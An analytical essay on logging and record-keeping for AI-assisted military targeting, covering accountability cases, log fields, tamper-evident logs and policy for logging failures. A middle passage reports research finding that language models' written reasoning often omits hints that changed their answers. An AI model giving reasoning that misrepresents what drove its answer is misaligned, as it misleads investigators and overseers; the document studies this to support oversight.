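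Missing records can harm people who have done nothing wrong. After a battle in southern Iraq in May 2004, Iraqi detainees accused British soldiers of murdering prisoners. Judges later criticised the Ministry of Defence for failing to disclose documents, and the government set up the Al-Sweady inquiry. In December 2014, more than ten years after the battle, the inquiry found that the murder allegations were entirely false, but that soldiers had mistreated some detainees. Earlier disclosure might have cleared the soldiers of murder several years sooner.

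Some soldiers need records to support claims for disability benefits, a purpose unrelated to blame. ProPublica and The Seattle Times reported in 2012 that US Army units had lost, destroyed or never kept field records from Iraq and Afghanistan. Some veterans then struggled to prove in their claims that they had been in combat.

On the morning after the Hawija strike, a Dutch F-16 filmed the damage. The committee asked for the video for years, and the ministry answered that staff had judged it not worth keeping and had overwritten it the next day. In March 2025, two months after the committee published its report and three days after a newspaper questioned the ministry's account, the minister announced that the video had turned up at an air base. It showed destruction well beyond the two target buildings, including in nearby residential areas.

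A second inquiry investigated what had happened to the video. It had been in the archives of two air bases all along, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de minister van Defensie* (2026), a letter to parliament. The inquiry found no sign that anyone had deliberately withheld it, and pointed to misunderstandings, staff turnover and confusion over terms. Excerpts had even appeared in a compilation that the ministry gave to the committee, but nobody recognised them. The inquiry also found that the video had limited operational use because American drones had taken better pictures. The episode mainly damaged trust. In the debate recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Rapport van de commissie-Sorgdrager naar de Nederlandse wapeninzet* (2025), a member of parliament called it the "absolute low point" and asked how anyone could still trust the government.

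The committee criticised the detachment commander's report before it had seen one of the main recordings available to him when he wrote it. Three outside experts then spent more than six months examining whether he had completed the report carefully, fully and truthfully. They finished in December 2025, ten and a half years after the strike. The minister's letter acknowledges the personal consequences for the commander and says tracing the video helped establish what information he had.

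A missing record protects an officer mainly when its contents would have been damaging and investigators have no other evidence. An officer who acted properly loses his best proof of it, and outsiders who can't tell him from one who acted improperly may suspect both. Before a strike, a commander can't know whether a record would help or hurt him, because that depends partly on facts he doesn't yet have. Commanders also rarely control the archive, so an officer who kept every required entry may still be unable to defend himself if the ministry can't find the file.

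## Choosing what to record and who enters it

Someone has to fill, store and protect every field in a log, so each field needs a good reason. A simple test is to remove a field and ask what an investigator could no longer work out. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) applies this test to records of decisions in general, such as releasing an image for publication. A reader who has only the record should be able to explain the decision, see how far to rely on it, repeat it and challenge it. A field that helps with none of these can be removed.

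### From questions to fields

The table applies the test to a strike on a target that software proposed.

| Field | Question that nobody could answer without it |
|---|---|
| Target number on every entry | Which entries belong to the same strike? |
| Identity and role of each person | Who nominated, checked, advised and approved? |
| Time of each step | What came first, and how long did each person have? |
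| Software and model version, with settings | Do the test results apply to the system the staff used? |
| Each input, its source and its age | Did the error start in the data? |
| Output, confidence and alternatives | What did the software propose, and what did it rank lower? |
| Screen contents | Could the user see the warning? |
| Acceptance, change or rejection | Did anyone alter what the software proposed? |
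| Reason | What persuaded the person? |
| Order or rule relied on | What were the limits, and did the strike stay within them? |
| Result | Was the label right, and whom did the strike harm? |

Some of these fields need more than one entry. Recording the age of an input, for example, requires both the date of the image and the date someone last checked its label.

The output field should also show whether software or a person first nominated the target. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. It also quotes the retired general David Petraeus, who believes a person made the final decision. Both claims may be true, but outsiders can't yet check either.

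For a strike that may harm civilians, the recorded reason has to explain how that harm was weighed against the military gain. Khachatryan, in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, argues that the law's proportionality test calls for a clear record of the information the system used, the options that staff considered or rejected, and how they struck the balance. In a hypothetical British training case, *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, a commander orders a strike recommended by software that used flawed data on civilian movements. The case suggests that the commander might have reconsidered if the system had stressed the limits of that data. To check this after a real strike, an investigator would need the harm estimate, its known gaps, and evidence of whether the screen displayed them.

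Brandes also warns that people read too much into words like "accepted" or "released". In a targeting cell, "confirmed" may mean only that an object looks like a missile launcher, but a busy commander could take it to mean that the area is clear of civilians. So the entry for an approval should include its scope, the conditions that must stay true and when it expires. Labels in a target database could have expiry dates too. If the "military" label on the Minab building had expired after two years, someone would have had to look at the building again or renew the label without looking, and that person's name would be in the log.

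### Extra fields for language models

A detector takes in an image and returns a label with a score. A language model works from text that several people and programs may have supplied, so its answer alone reveals little about what shaped it. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe an invented bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators need to know which model version was running, and with which instructions and settings, but such details are often scattered across configuration files and emails. A targeting log for a language model should therefore include:

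- the full prompt, including standing instructions that the user doesn't see
- the model version and the settings that control its answers
- each document the model retrieved, with its date
- each tool call, meaning a command the model sends to another program, with the result or error
- the answer as the user saw it

If a model tells an operator that nobody has reported civilians near target T-0412, it may have searched a week of reports and found nothing, searched only the last hour, or received an error because the database was offline. The answer would read the same in each case, and only a record of the tool call would show which had happened. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, describes a software pattern that makes a log entry before and after each tool call, and another if the call fails. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026), a design for computer-security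 teams, keeps a record of each step from the user's request to the analyst's conclusion, including the database query that the model wrote.

The log has to include the answer itself because staff can't rely on getting the same answer again. Many models answer the same prompt differently each time, and the documents the model used may have changed.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text doesn't prove how the model reached its answer, though an investigator might take it as an explanation. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic slipped hints into test questions and looked at cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in about 25 percent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39 percent. Both models are now old, and *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026)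 examines how such percentages also depend on the way researchers classify the text.

The underlying problem extends beyond those two models. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), a model produces its reasoning text after, alongside or only partly through the computations that produce the answer. Training also rewards reasons that people find acceptable, whether or not those reasons influenced the answer. The text tends to be more closely connected to the answer on problems that need more computation, so it is sometimes informative, but a reader can't easily tell when.

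A log should therefore store the model's written reasoning as one more output of the software. Investigators can still use it for leads. For example, if the reasoning cites a report that the model never retrieved, the logged tool calls will show the discrepancy. Staff should not paste the model's reasoning into the field for a person's reason, because the record would then credit the commander with reasons they never had.

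### Lightening the load, and what each shortcut loses

The most effective way to reduce the burden is to have software record whatever it can. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes passive record-keeping, in which software records events automatically, from active record-keeping, in which people enter what software can't capture. On a targeting platform, staff would then enter little beyond their reasons, advice and doubts.

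Automatic capture misses whatever happens away from the platform. A login identifies an account but not necessarily the person at the keyboard, and a doubt that an analyst calls across the room goes unrecorded. A single key that marks "doubt raised", with details added later, would capture some of these spoken doubts.

Having staff pick reasons from a menu of codes saves time and lets reviewers count how often each one is used, though an unusual case may not fit any code. The options need specific wording. A reviewer can find "launch rail visible" to be false of a particular vehicle, but "meets target criteria" could apply to any vehicle. The menu also needs unflattering options, such as "no time for a second source", so that an officer in that position doesn't have to pick something untrue.

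Free text isn't reliably better than codes. Brandes examined 25 statements that online platforms had filed under an EU law requiring them to give reasons when they restrict content. In 18 of them, no free-text field explained why the item broke the rule, and one platform had filled the required field for facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". The exact count is uncertain because a language model did the grading, though Brandes checked it. A cell could reasonably use codes for most cases and require a typed sentence only when someone rejects a recommendation, dismisses a warning or chooses "other".

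When many engagements follow from one decision, a single entry can cover them all. An air-defence officer could record the area, the period, the type of target and the reason once, and the system would then log each firing automatically. However, nobody would record why a particular object was judged to be that type of target. An entry authorising a Patriot crew to engage anti-radiation missiles would have seemed to cover the British Tornado that was mistaken for one and shot down in 2003. Only the sensor data from that firing could have revealed the mistake. A mistake in the officer's entry would affect every engagement under it, so the entry should state what ends the authorisation, such as friendly aircraft entering the area.

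A force can also keep more detail on graver or stranger cases. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, proposes three levels, with estimated sizes:

| Level | Used for | Size of one record |
|---|---|---|
| Lightweight | Every decision | 200–500 bytes |
| Sampled | Decisions that cross a risk threshold | 2–5 kilobytes |
| Full | High-stakes or abnormal decisions | 5–20 kilobytes |

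These sizes exclude stored images and video. Over a field radio that carries 5 kilobits per second, the largest lightweight record would take less than a second to send and the largest full record would take 32 seconds. At a headquarters, record size hardly matters, because 1,000 full records would fill only 20 megabytes. A headquarters should therefore capture the full text of every case automatically and use the levels to decide how much people have to enter. Each record in Solozobov's schema also includes its level, so a reader can tell a deliberately short record from a damaged one.

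Commanders need to decide in advance what will trigger more detailed logging. In *ANASSA* (2026), a design for AI agents that work with geographic data, factors such as an action's consequences, uncertainty and conflicting evidence determine when a person must authorise it. A targeting cell could use these factors as logging triggers and add old data, a nearby protected site and any warning that someone dismissed.

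Such triggers can miss a dangerous case that looks routine. A trigger for protected sites would have missed the Minab school if it relied on the same database that listed the building as military. A trigger for old data would have flagged the school, but it might also have flagged most of the other targets on the list. Recording a random sample of routine cases in full gives partial protection. It also gives officers less reason to describe a case as routine to avoid the extra work.

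### What a log can show about human judgement

The hardest thing to record is whether a person thought about the decision. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes software that helps guard a military camp. Its users must click on each report to acknowledge it, and the paper treats these clicks, along with logging and the system's explanations, as a means of traceability. But a click shows only that someone using that account clicked at that time. The person may have studied the report for a minute or clicked just to clear it from the screen.

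The time a user spends on a screen and the sources they open are better evidence, but both can mislead. An experienced analyst may need only four seconds to recognize an obvious launcher, while a tired one may stare at the image for a minute and take in nothing. In the interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people described staying active in exchanges with an AI without reasoning about the content. One person associated being less engaged with tiredness and slouching, which a click log would not record.

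*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero isn't really reviewing its work. A rejection rate of zero is strong evidence of this only over many cases. Suppose the software is wrong about 5 percent of candidates and its errors are independent of one another. There is a 36 percent chance that 20 candidates in a row contain no errors, so accepting all 20 is weak evidence of poor review. For 200 in a row, the chance is 0.95 to the power of 200, or less than 1 in 25,000, so an analyst who accepts them all has almost certainly let errors through.

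A high rejection rate doesn't prove that an analyst has good judgement, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out. The analyst may be rejecting correct labels, or rejecting a few harmless ones to look careful, so reviewers also have to read individual cases. Some staff do manipulate records when their work is measured. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 23 of 100 practitioners said employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described people changing data in bulk to meet their performance targets and changing it back after the audit.

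Planted errors are harder to game because the reviewer knows the right answer. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests mixing wrong proposals into the real ones to see whether people catch them, with a block that stops any test action before it takes effect. If that block failed in a targeting cell, someone could die. Exercises are safer for such tests, but staff there expect to be tested and are probably more alert than on an ordinary night.

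Alternatively, the analyst could record a label before seeing the software's. The log then contains an independent judgement and shows how often the two labels differ. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends this, and it fits the earlier experiment in which people who chose first followed wrong advice less often. It takes time, so a cell might do it for only one candidate in ten.

Rules on giving reasons can make careless approval more likely. Solozobov's schema requires a name and a reason when a person overrides the software. It requires neither when nobody overrides the software and staff log the decision as the model's output, so agreeing would be less work for a tired analyst. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends documenting a reason for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of agreements. Staff can avoid the gap in the schema by logging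 each approval as a human decision, which always requires a name and a reason.

Nobody has established how many seconds separate a real review from an automatic one in targeting. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that experiments on oversight of AI mostly use artificial tasks and indirect measures. Commanders can use approval times to find overloaded shifts and badly designed screens, but a four-second approval alone is not enough reason to discipline an analyst.

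### A complete record for one strike

The fictional record below expands the earlier three-line log of target T-0412. It uses job titles instead of names. Software adds the target number and each person's identity and role to every entry.

| Time (UTC) | Entry | Who or what enters it |
|---|---|---|
| 07:30:00 | Order 17: strike mobile missile launchers in area B until 12:00 if no civilian deaths expected | Operations officer, once for all such targets |
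| 09:41:07 | Inputs: live drone video D-17; radar track R-88, which starts at 08:52 | Software |
| 09:41:07 | Detector 3.2: "missile launcher", 0.87; second label "tanker truck", 0.09; ranked 3rd of 11 | Software |
| 09:41:40 | Question to language model: any reports of civilians within 300 metres? | Operator |
| 09:41:52 | Model version and full prompt; search of last 24 hours, no error, no reports found; full answer | Software |
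| 09:42:10 | Analyst's screen: five top candidates, label and score, satellite image S-203 with its time (06:10); second label and radar start time in a closed panel | Software |
| 09:43:52 | Label confirmed, code 14: "launch rail visible in image"; S-203 open for 61 seconds; panel not opened | Analyst 2 picks the code; software enters the rest |
| 09:48:05 | Advice L-0412: lawful under order 17 if vehicle has not moved and no civilians within 150 metres | Legal adviser |
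| 09:49:30 | Weapon option 2 of 3 approved, code 5: "smallest blast"; approval lapses at 10:05 | Commander picks option and code; software enters the rest |
| 09:54:48 | Vehicle has not moved; nobody visible nearby | Operator confirms; software saves the video frame |
| 09:55:20 | Weapon released; impact at 09:56:31 | Weapon system |
| 11:20:00 | Wreckage probably a water truck; no casualties visible | Assessment analyst |

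The full record shows that the satellite image dates from 06:10, but the radar track starts at 08:52, when the vehicle arrived. The analyst had confirmed a water truck as a launcher using an image of a launcher that had since left. The earlier three-line version would have suggested a careful process.

The detector also mislabelled the truck, and the screen design hid the arrival time that would have exposed the mismatch. An investigator could recommend a fix for each problem. The record supports the lawyer and the commander, who had relied on a confirmation they had little reason to doubt. It can't show whether the analyst noticed the time on the image.

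The people under time pressure had little to record. The analyst and the commander each picked one code, which would take about 20 seconds in total, and the operator typed one question and confirmed one observation. The lawyer would have had to give the advice anyway. Staff wrote the order before the target appeared and added the result afterwards as a new entry, so they didn't have to alter earlier entries.

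### Published schemas and how well they work

Several researchers have published schemas, which are fixed lists of fields that software can check. Solozobov's is among the most complete, covering inputs with their versions, the model's output and confidence, alternatives, the age of the oldest input, and any human override with the time it took. It would hold most of the T-0412 record, but it has no field for what the screen showed or which sources the analyst opened, so it would not record the closed panel. ANASSA includes the evidence the approver viewed. The schema in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) would reject a record that lacked a named reviewer, the model and prompt versions, or a reason for each human intervention.

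Solozobov also describes a schema for a prototype military battle-management system that links each piece of data to the data it came from, so that staff can trace a bad recommendation back step by step. The method works only if every program sends its messages through the same channel, so it would have missed the 2019 remark about the Minab school.

The evidence that these schemas work is thin. Solozobov compared his schema with more than 25 existing formats and estimated its speed from other people's measurements, but did not measure a working version. He acknowledges that the schema records whether an override occurred, not whether the oversight was meaningful.

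Brandes tested his schema on three invented records. He made 164 copies of them, each with one defect, and ran them through the schema's automatic check. The check caught all 51 copies that lacked a required section but none of the other 113, which had blank answers, missing specialist fields or contradictions. It also accepted a record with every important answer blank. Three further checks caught the remaining defects, but Brandes had written both the checks and the defects, so the result is weak evidence of how the checks would perform on real records.

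*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026), a separate test with 64 synthetic cases, examined whether the available records could establish facts such as who acted, on what authority and on what basis. A simple rule that treated any trace as sufficient overstated what the records could establish in 75 percent of cases. A method that checked each question separately never overstated it, but its average accuracy was only about 56 percent. A contractor's assurance that a platform "has full logging" is therefore weak evidence that an investigator could reconstruct a strike from the logs.

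None of these tests involved a targeting cell. Automatic checks of a single record also cannot establish whether it is true. Brandes changed a reviewer's dissent to agreement in one of his records, and the record still passed all four checks. An investigator could have discovered the change only by comparing the record with a log that the decision-maker had not written.

A schema should specify who or what enters each field. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) lists named writers among its conditions for a claim that an auditor can check, along with a fixed policy, a defined period and a rule for deciding. The analyst in the T-0412 case could have picked a false reason code, but software that the analyst did not control recorded the radar start time and the unopened panel.

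## Writing and protecting the log without delaying the action

The radar start time and the unopened panel in the T-0412 record can help an investigator only if the software saved them before anything crashed and nobody changed them afterwards. Saving an entry takes much longer than protecting it against changes. A commander will notice the delay only if the software must finish saving an entry before the next step can begin.

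### Waiting for the disk or writing in parallel

When a program saves a log entry, the operating system normally keeps it in memory and copies it to the disk a little later. The program carries on at once, but a power failure before the copy destroys the entry. To make sure the entry survives a crash, the program can request an immediate copy, but it then does nothing else until the disk confirms the copy.

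In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) argues that no design can avoid this choice. If the software lets the user go ahead before the entry is on the disk, the action is under way for a time while its record exists only in memory. Faster background writing can shorten that time but can't remove it.

Beshane measured both methods on RuntimeGuard-AI, a prototype that checks each request to an AI system against a rule and logs the decision. The tests used 20 rounds of 1,000 requests, with 2,048 bytes per request, and ran with four parallel workers on one computer with an Apple M4 Pro chip.

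| What the software did before answering | Median delay | Slowest 1% took at least | Decisions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked the rule, kept no log | 0.001 ms | 0.003 ms | 1.7 million |
| Signed an entry and left it in memory | 0.14 ms | 0.24 ms | 27,000 |
| Signed an entry and waited for the disk | 16 ms | 30–34 ms | 240 |

Waiting for the disk was over 100 times slower, but a targeting cell would hardly notice the delay. The full T-0412 record has twelve entries, so waiting for each one would add about 0.2 seconds to a process that took 14 minutes from detection to weapon release. At the prototype's speed, writing the records for 1,000 such targets in a day would take about 50 seconds.

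These figures apply to one machine with no network. Much of the 16 milliseconds was spent queueing, because the prototype writes entries strictly in order. The median was about 4 milliseconds with one worker and 32 with eight. Beshane acknowledges that an earlier paper on the same system reported speeds that its released prototype did not reproduce. Buyers therefore have good reason to repeat such measurements on the platform itself.

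Some software can't wait even 16 milliseconds. Guidance software may correct a missile's aim hundreds of times a second, and an operating system handles thousands of small events each second. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes Nitro, a logger built for operating-system events. It records system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system, such as opening a file. An investigator can use these records to find out whether someone broke into a platform.

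Nitro writes the log in parallel. It protects each entry against alteration immediately but keeps it in memory at first. Every 200 milliseconds it moves entries to a shared buffer, and every second it passes them to the program that saves them, so a crash could destroy roughly the last second of the log.

Parallel writing can also lose entries without a crash if they arrive faster than the software can save them. Zhao and colleagues ran seven stress tests, 30 times each, on virtual machines with 36 processor cores and 300 gigabytes of memory. Under the heaviest load, Nitro lost between 0 and 2.2 percent of its data and an older system, QuickLog2, lost between 31 and 98 percent. A third system, NoDrop, loses nothing because it makes programs wait for each entry. In a separate comparison on Intel hardware, NoDrop added on average more than ten times as much processor time as Nitro did.

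These losses happen when a machine is busiest, which for a targeting platform probably means the first day of a war. It may be tolerable to lose 2 percent of the records of file openings, but not of strike approvals. A platform should therefore wait for the record to reach the disk when it logs a recommendation, a human decision or a weapon release, and log sensor streams and system calls in parallel with its other work.

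A time limit on waiting for the disk would keep a faulty one from delaying an urgent decision. Beshane's prototype returns a signed receipt showing whether the entry had reached the disk. If the disk had not confirmed the entry within, say, a tenth of a second, a targeting platform could mark it as unconfirmed and let an air-defence crew proceed.

### Chained digests and Merkle trees

Someone may try to change an entry after it is written to disk. A tamper-evident log lets others detect later changes or deletions by using digests, which are short fingerprints that software calculates from records. The widely used SHA-256 method always produces a 32-byte digest, and changing one character of the record produces a completely different digest.

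In a chained log, each digest also covers the digest before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is the method of calculation, h(i) is the digest of entry i, and h(0) is an agreed starting value, such as a row of zeros. The last digest therefore depends on every record in the log.

Suppose someone changes "panel not opened" to "panel opened" to make the analyst in the T-0412 case look more careful. The digests below are invented and shortened to four characters.

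| Entry | Record | Original digest | Digest after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detector: "missile launcher", 0.87 | 7a1c | 7a1c |
| 2 | Analyst 2 confirms label; panel not opened (changed to "opened") | e05b | 49d2 |
| 3 | Commander approves weapon option 2 | c3f8 | 1b76 |

Nobody touched the third record, but its digest has changed too. An investigator who has the original digests can see that the first mismatch is at entry 2. However, a forger with full access to the machine could replace all the stored digests, and the log would look consistent again. The forgery could then be detected only if someone else already held c3f8. If a single digest is stored at another headquarters, investigators can use it to detect changes to any entry that came before it.

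With a chain, a reviewer who wants to check one entry may have to recalculate thousands of others. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software calculates a digest for each record, then a digest for each pair of digests, and repeats the pairing until only one digest, called the root, is left. To show that a record belongs to a batch of 12,000, the reviewer needs the record, the root and 14 other digests, which take up 448 bytes.

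Beshane's prototype took 97 milliseconds to build and sign a tree for 100,000 records, and about four microseconds to check that one record was in it. It builds the tree after saving the entries, so users don't have to wait for it. The method also helps with secrecy, because a court could verify the T-0412 entries without seeing those for any other target.

### Keys that a captured machine no longer has

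Anyone can calculate a digest, so it doesn't show who wrote an entry. To show that, the software adds an authentication code, which is like a digest but requires a secret key. The key has to be on the machine that writes the log, so an enemy who captures the machine may find it.

Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* reduces this danger by having the machine destroy each key after one use. Headquarters and the machine start with the same secret key. After each entry, the machine calculates the next key as a digest of the current one, then overwrites the current one. Nobody can work backwards from a digest, so an enemy who captures the machine after entry 500 gets the key for entry 501 but can't calculate the keys for the first 500 entries. Headquarters still has the starting key, so it can calculate all the others and check every entry.

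The same scheme also encrypts the log. The machine derives a separate encryption key for each entry and destroys it after use, so an enemy who captures the disk can't read past entries. This removes much of the secrecy objection to storing records near the front. But the unit can't read its own past entries either, unless headquarters supplies the keys. Staff will need a readable working copy for the current fight, and they should keep it short because an enemy could capture it.

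Headquarters can also control what each reviewer reads. The encryption key depends partly on the type of entry, so headquarters could give a reviewer the keys to the legal advice but not to the sensor data.

The machine has to protect each entry immediately. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers took control of a computer and altered entries that were waiting to be protected. Nitro therefore adds the authentication code at once and delays only the saving. It also guards against an intruder who deletes the latest entries and restores an older code that matches the shortened log. When Zhao and colleagues simulated two attacks 20 times each, Nitro detected the tampering every time and correctly identified the intact entries.

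Units that have lost contact with headquarters can protect one another's logs. Schneier and Kelsey propose that machines exchange their latest digests and log what they receive. Two vehicles in the same company could do this over a cable. A forger would then have to alter both logs to hide a change in one.

### What these protections do not prevent

None of these methods ensures that an entry is accurate. If the detector labels a water truck as a missile launcher, or an officer gives a false reason, the chain preserves the false entry just as it would a true one. It also can't reveal a warning that the software never logged.

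Log entries made after an enemy or intruder takes over the machine are worthless as evidence, and investigators may not know when the takeover happened. Schneier and Kelsey point out that a careful attacker could log a fake break-in hours after the real one.

The times in a log may be wrong too. Beshane's prototype does not verify the time stamps it receives. In the T-0412 case, a faulty radar clock could have hidden the mismatch between the satellite image and the radar track. Numbering the entries at least preserves their order on each machine.

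Cryptography can reveal that someone has deleted a log, but it can't prevent the deletion. Schneier and Kelsey note that prevention requires a medium that nobody can erase, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. British special forces staff reportedly deleted data in 2016. If another organisation had held digests of that data, it could have proved that files were missing, but not what they contained.

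The most serious gap is that an organisation holding the log, the keys and the only copies of the digests can produce a second version of events that passes every check. Beshane says detecting this takes an outside witness. The Pentagon could send a congressional committee the root of each day's Merkle tree, a 32-byte value that reveals nothing about any strike. The committee could use these roots to test whether the records it later received were the original ones.

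### Digests first, records later, video on request

A missile may destroy a disk that can survive a power failure, so a unit also needs a copy of its log elsewhere. If the unit stores records until a link returns, it has to decide which to send first.

The following example assumes 1,000 targets, each with twelve 4-kilobyte log entries and ten minutes of video at 5 megabits per second. The unit has a link of 256 kilobits per second that carries nothing else.

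| What the unit sends | Size | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A 32-byte digest of each entry | 384 kilobytes | 12 seconds |
| The entries themselves | 48 megabytes | 25 minutes |
| The video | 375 gigabytes | About 136 days |

The unit should send the digests first because once headquarters has them, nobody in the unit can change an entry without detection. But headquarters can't reconstruct an entry from its digest, so if the enemy destroyed the unit a minute later, headquarters would know how many entries were lost but not what they contained. The unit should follow the digests with a short summary of each strike. Solozobov proposes lightweight records of up to 500 bytes, and at that size 1,000 summaries would take 16 seconds to send.

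Beshane warns that digests don't hide information that has only a few possible values. If an entry could only be "approved" or "rejected", an enemy who intercepted its digest could calculate the digest of each value and see which one matched. Adding a secret random number to each entry before calculating its digest prevents this.

Most of the video can stay where it is. Sending a digest and the storage location of each video file would add only a few seconds, and headquarters could later use the digest to check that a file was the original. An investigator could request the few videos that mattered, each of which would take a little over three hours to send. A courier could carry all 375 gigabytes on one ordinary drive. In the Hawija case, the Dutch ministry might have learned from a central list of files and locations that the video it thought it had overwritten was still at two air bases.

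The same order works on much slower radios. At 5 kilobits per second, about the best speed Rebolo and his co-authors measured between Portuguese Army radios, a unit with ten targets would need 6 seconds to send the digests, 13 minutes for the entries and 69 days for the video. Those radios also lost some messages. If the entries are numbered, headquarters can see which are missing and ask for them again, so the unit should keep its copy until headquarters confirms it has everything.

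A unit that must stay silent can send its digests later or by courier. If only a voice line is available, Schneier and Kelsey estimate that the message registering a new log could be cut to about 22 digits and read aloud. *Minimizing Bandwidth for Remote Access to Cryptographically Protected Audit Logs* (Kelsey and Schneier, 1999) later described a way to reduce the data needed to verify a log over a slow link.

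### Flight recorders and the "ethical black box"

Aircraft have long carried recorders that save data locally without any work by the crew. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), a flight data recorder typically holds the last 17 to 25 hours, and the equivalent in a car may hold as little as 30 seconds. Both overwrite their oldest data.

Some robotics researchers want robots to carry something similar, called an ethical black box. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues drafted an open standard for one in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). The box would record what the robot sensed, what its control software decided and how it moved. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) adds the operator's behaviour and the effects of the robot's actions to this list, and notes that choosing which data to collect is hard.

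Such a box may explain less than its supporters hope. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that it would let an investigator discover "exactly why" a robot made a wrong decision. That is plausible for the robots the paper discusses, because they have a separate component for ethical reasoning whose steps the box can save, but a neural network that labels vehicles has no such steps. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (2024), Winfield, Webb and colleagues staged an accident with volunteers, and the investigators used the box's data alongside witness interviews.

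Investigators can usually search an air crash site for the recorder, but an attacking force may never reach the place it struck to recover one. A drone that returns safely keeps recording and may overwrite its record of the strike within a day. Releasing a weapon should therefore make the recorder save a protected copy of the preceding minutes and of what follows.

Commanders may also fear that a recorder will interfere with the weapon. During the 1991 Gulf War, Israeli commanders used portable data recorders on their Patriot batteries, but American commanders did not because they believed the recorders could shut the batteries down unexpectedly. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by the audit office of the US Congress, describes what followed.

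On 11 February the Army received Israeli data showing a fault in the Patriot. Its computer lost a little precision whenever it converted its clock time, and the error grew the longer the system ran. After eight hours, the area in which the radar searched for an incoming missile had shifted by 20 percent. At that rate, the radar would search in the wrong place after about 20 hours. The Army corrected the software but did not work out the 20-hour limit, and on 21 February it warned users only about "very long run times". Four days later, a day before the corrected software arrived, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia that had been running for more than 100 hours failed to track a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers.

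Data from the Israeli recorders had revealed the fault two weeks before the deaths. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock, so a clearer warning might have prevented the deaths. GAO does not say whether the American commanders' fear of a shutdown was justified. For lack of data, the Army also could not show how well the Patriot had worked. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed target for only about 9 percent of launches.

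Engineers can reduce the risk that a faulty recorder interferes with the weapon by connecting the two through a link that carries data only from the weapon to the recorder. Commanders would still want to see the link work in an exercise before trusting it in combat.

### What to do when logging fails

Any logging system will sometimes fail, so the force has to decide in advance whether a failure should stop the action. STIG Viewer's *The application must shut down by default upon audit failure* (2025) reproduces a Pentagon security rule that requires an application to shut down if it can't log, unless keeping it available is an overriding concern and a security officer has approved the exception. An exempt application must overwrite its oldest entries if the disk is full, or store entries locally if it loses contact with a central server.

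The federal control behind this rule is more flexible. STIG Viewer's *Response To Audit Processing Failures* shows that each organisation can choose its response according to the type, location or severity of the failure. A force could therefore write specific rules for targeting.

Shutting down by default when logging fails would be dangerous in combat because an enemy could stop the platform by jamming a link or filling a disk. Losing the link to headquarters should never block an action by itself if the unit can still record locally. Overwriting the oldest entries is also a poor choice for targeting logs because it would erase records from the first day of a campaign. When storage runs low, the platform should first delete video that has a confirmed copy elsewhere.

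The harder case is when local recording fails too.

| Action | Link lost, local recording works | Local recording also fails |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | Proceed with a local record | Proceed and reconstruct later |
| Planned strike | Proceed with a local record | Wait for a backup, unless a named officer overrides |
| Autonomous weapon | Proceed with a local record | Don't activate; if already active, hand over control or take no new targets |

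In self-defence, a crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile should be able to fire even if the system cannot write to the log, for example because a disk is full. Staff can reconstruct the engagement the same day from radar data, radio recordings, the number of missiles fired and the crew's statements. They should mark these entries as reconstructed and record when they wrote them, so that nobody mistakes them for machine records made at the time. This rule needs a narrow definition of self-defence, such as an attack that is under way or about to begin, because almost any enemy launcher threatens someone eventually.

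A planned strike can usually wait, since staff may have worked on the target for days or months and switching to a spare computer or a paper form takes minutes. But waiting can harm civilians if, for example, staff chose 3 a.m. because workers fill the building next door by 8. A named officer should therefore be able to override the block and write the reason on paper.

The case for blocking is strongest for an autonomous weapon, because its data may be the only evidence of why it attacked a target. UNECE, the UN commission that sets vehicle rules used in many countries, has a similar rule for cars that steer themselves in a motorway lane. The driver can switch the system on only if its data recorder works. If the recorder fails on the road, the system must immediately ask the driver to take over, and it keeps driving while it waits. If the driver doesn't respond, it normally waits at least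 ten seconds before beginning a controlled stop. According to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, the recorder's main purpose is to monitor safety and show when the system was in control, not to settle liability.

An autonomous weapon could follow the same sequence. If its recorder failed after activation, it would hand control to an operator. If it had no link to an operator, it would take no new targets and return or make itself safe. A missile in its last seconds of flight should continue, because it could hit something else if aborted. Interceptors that defend against incoming missiles should follow the rule for self-defence.

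A drone that explodes on impact destroys its own memory, so its recorder should count as working if the control station has saved its part of the record before activation and the drone can try to send its target data before it hits.

This rule could sometimes leave a commander with only a less precise weapon, such as unguided artillery, which might kill more civilians. An override may then be right, but it should require approval from a more senior officer than a planned strike does, because there may be no way to reconstruct afterwards what the autonomous weapon detected.

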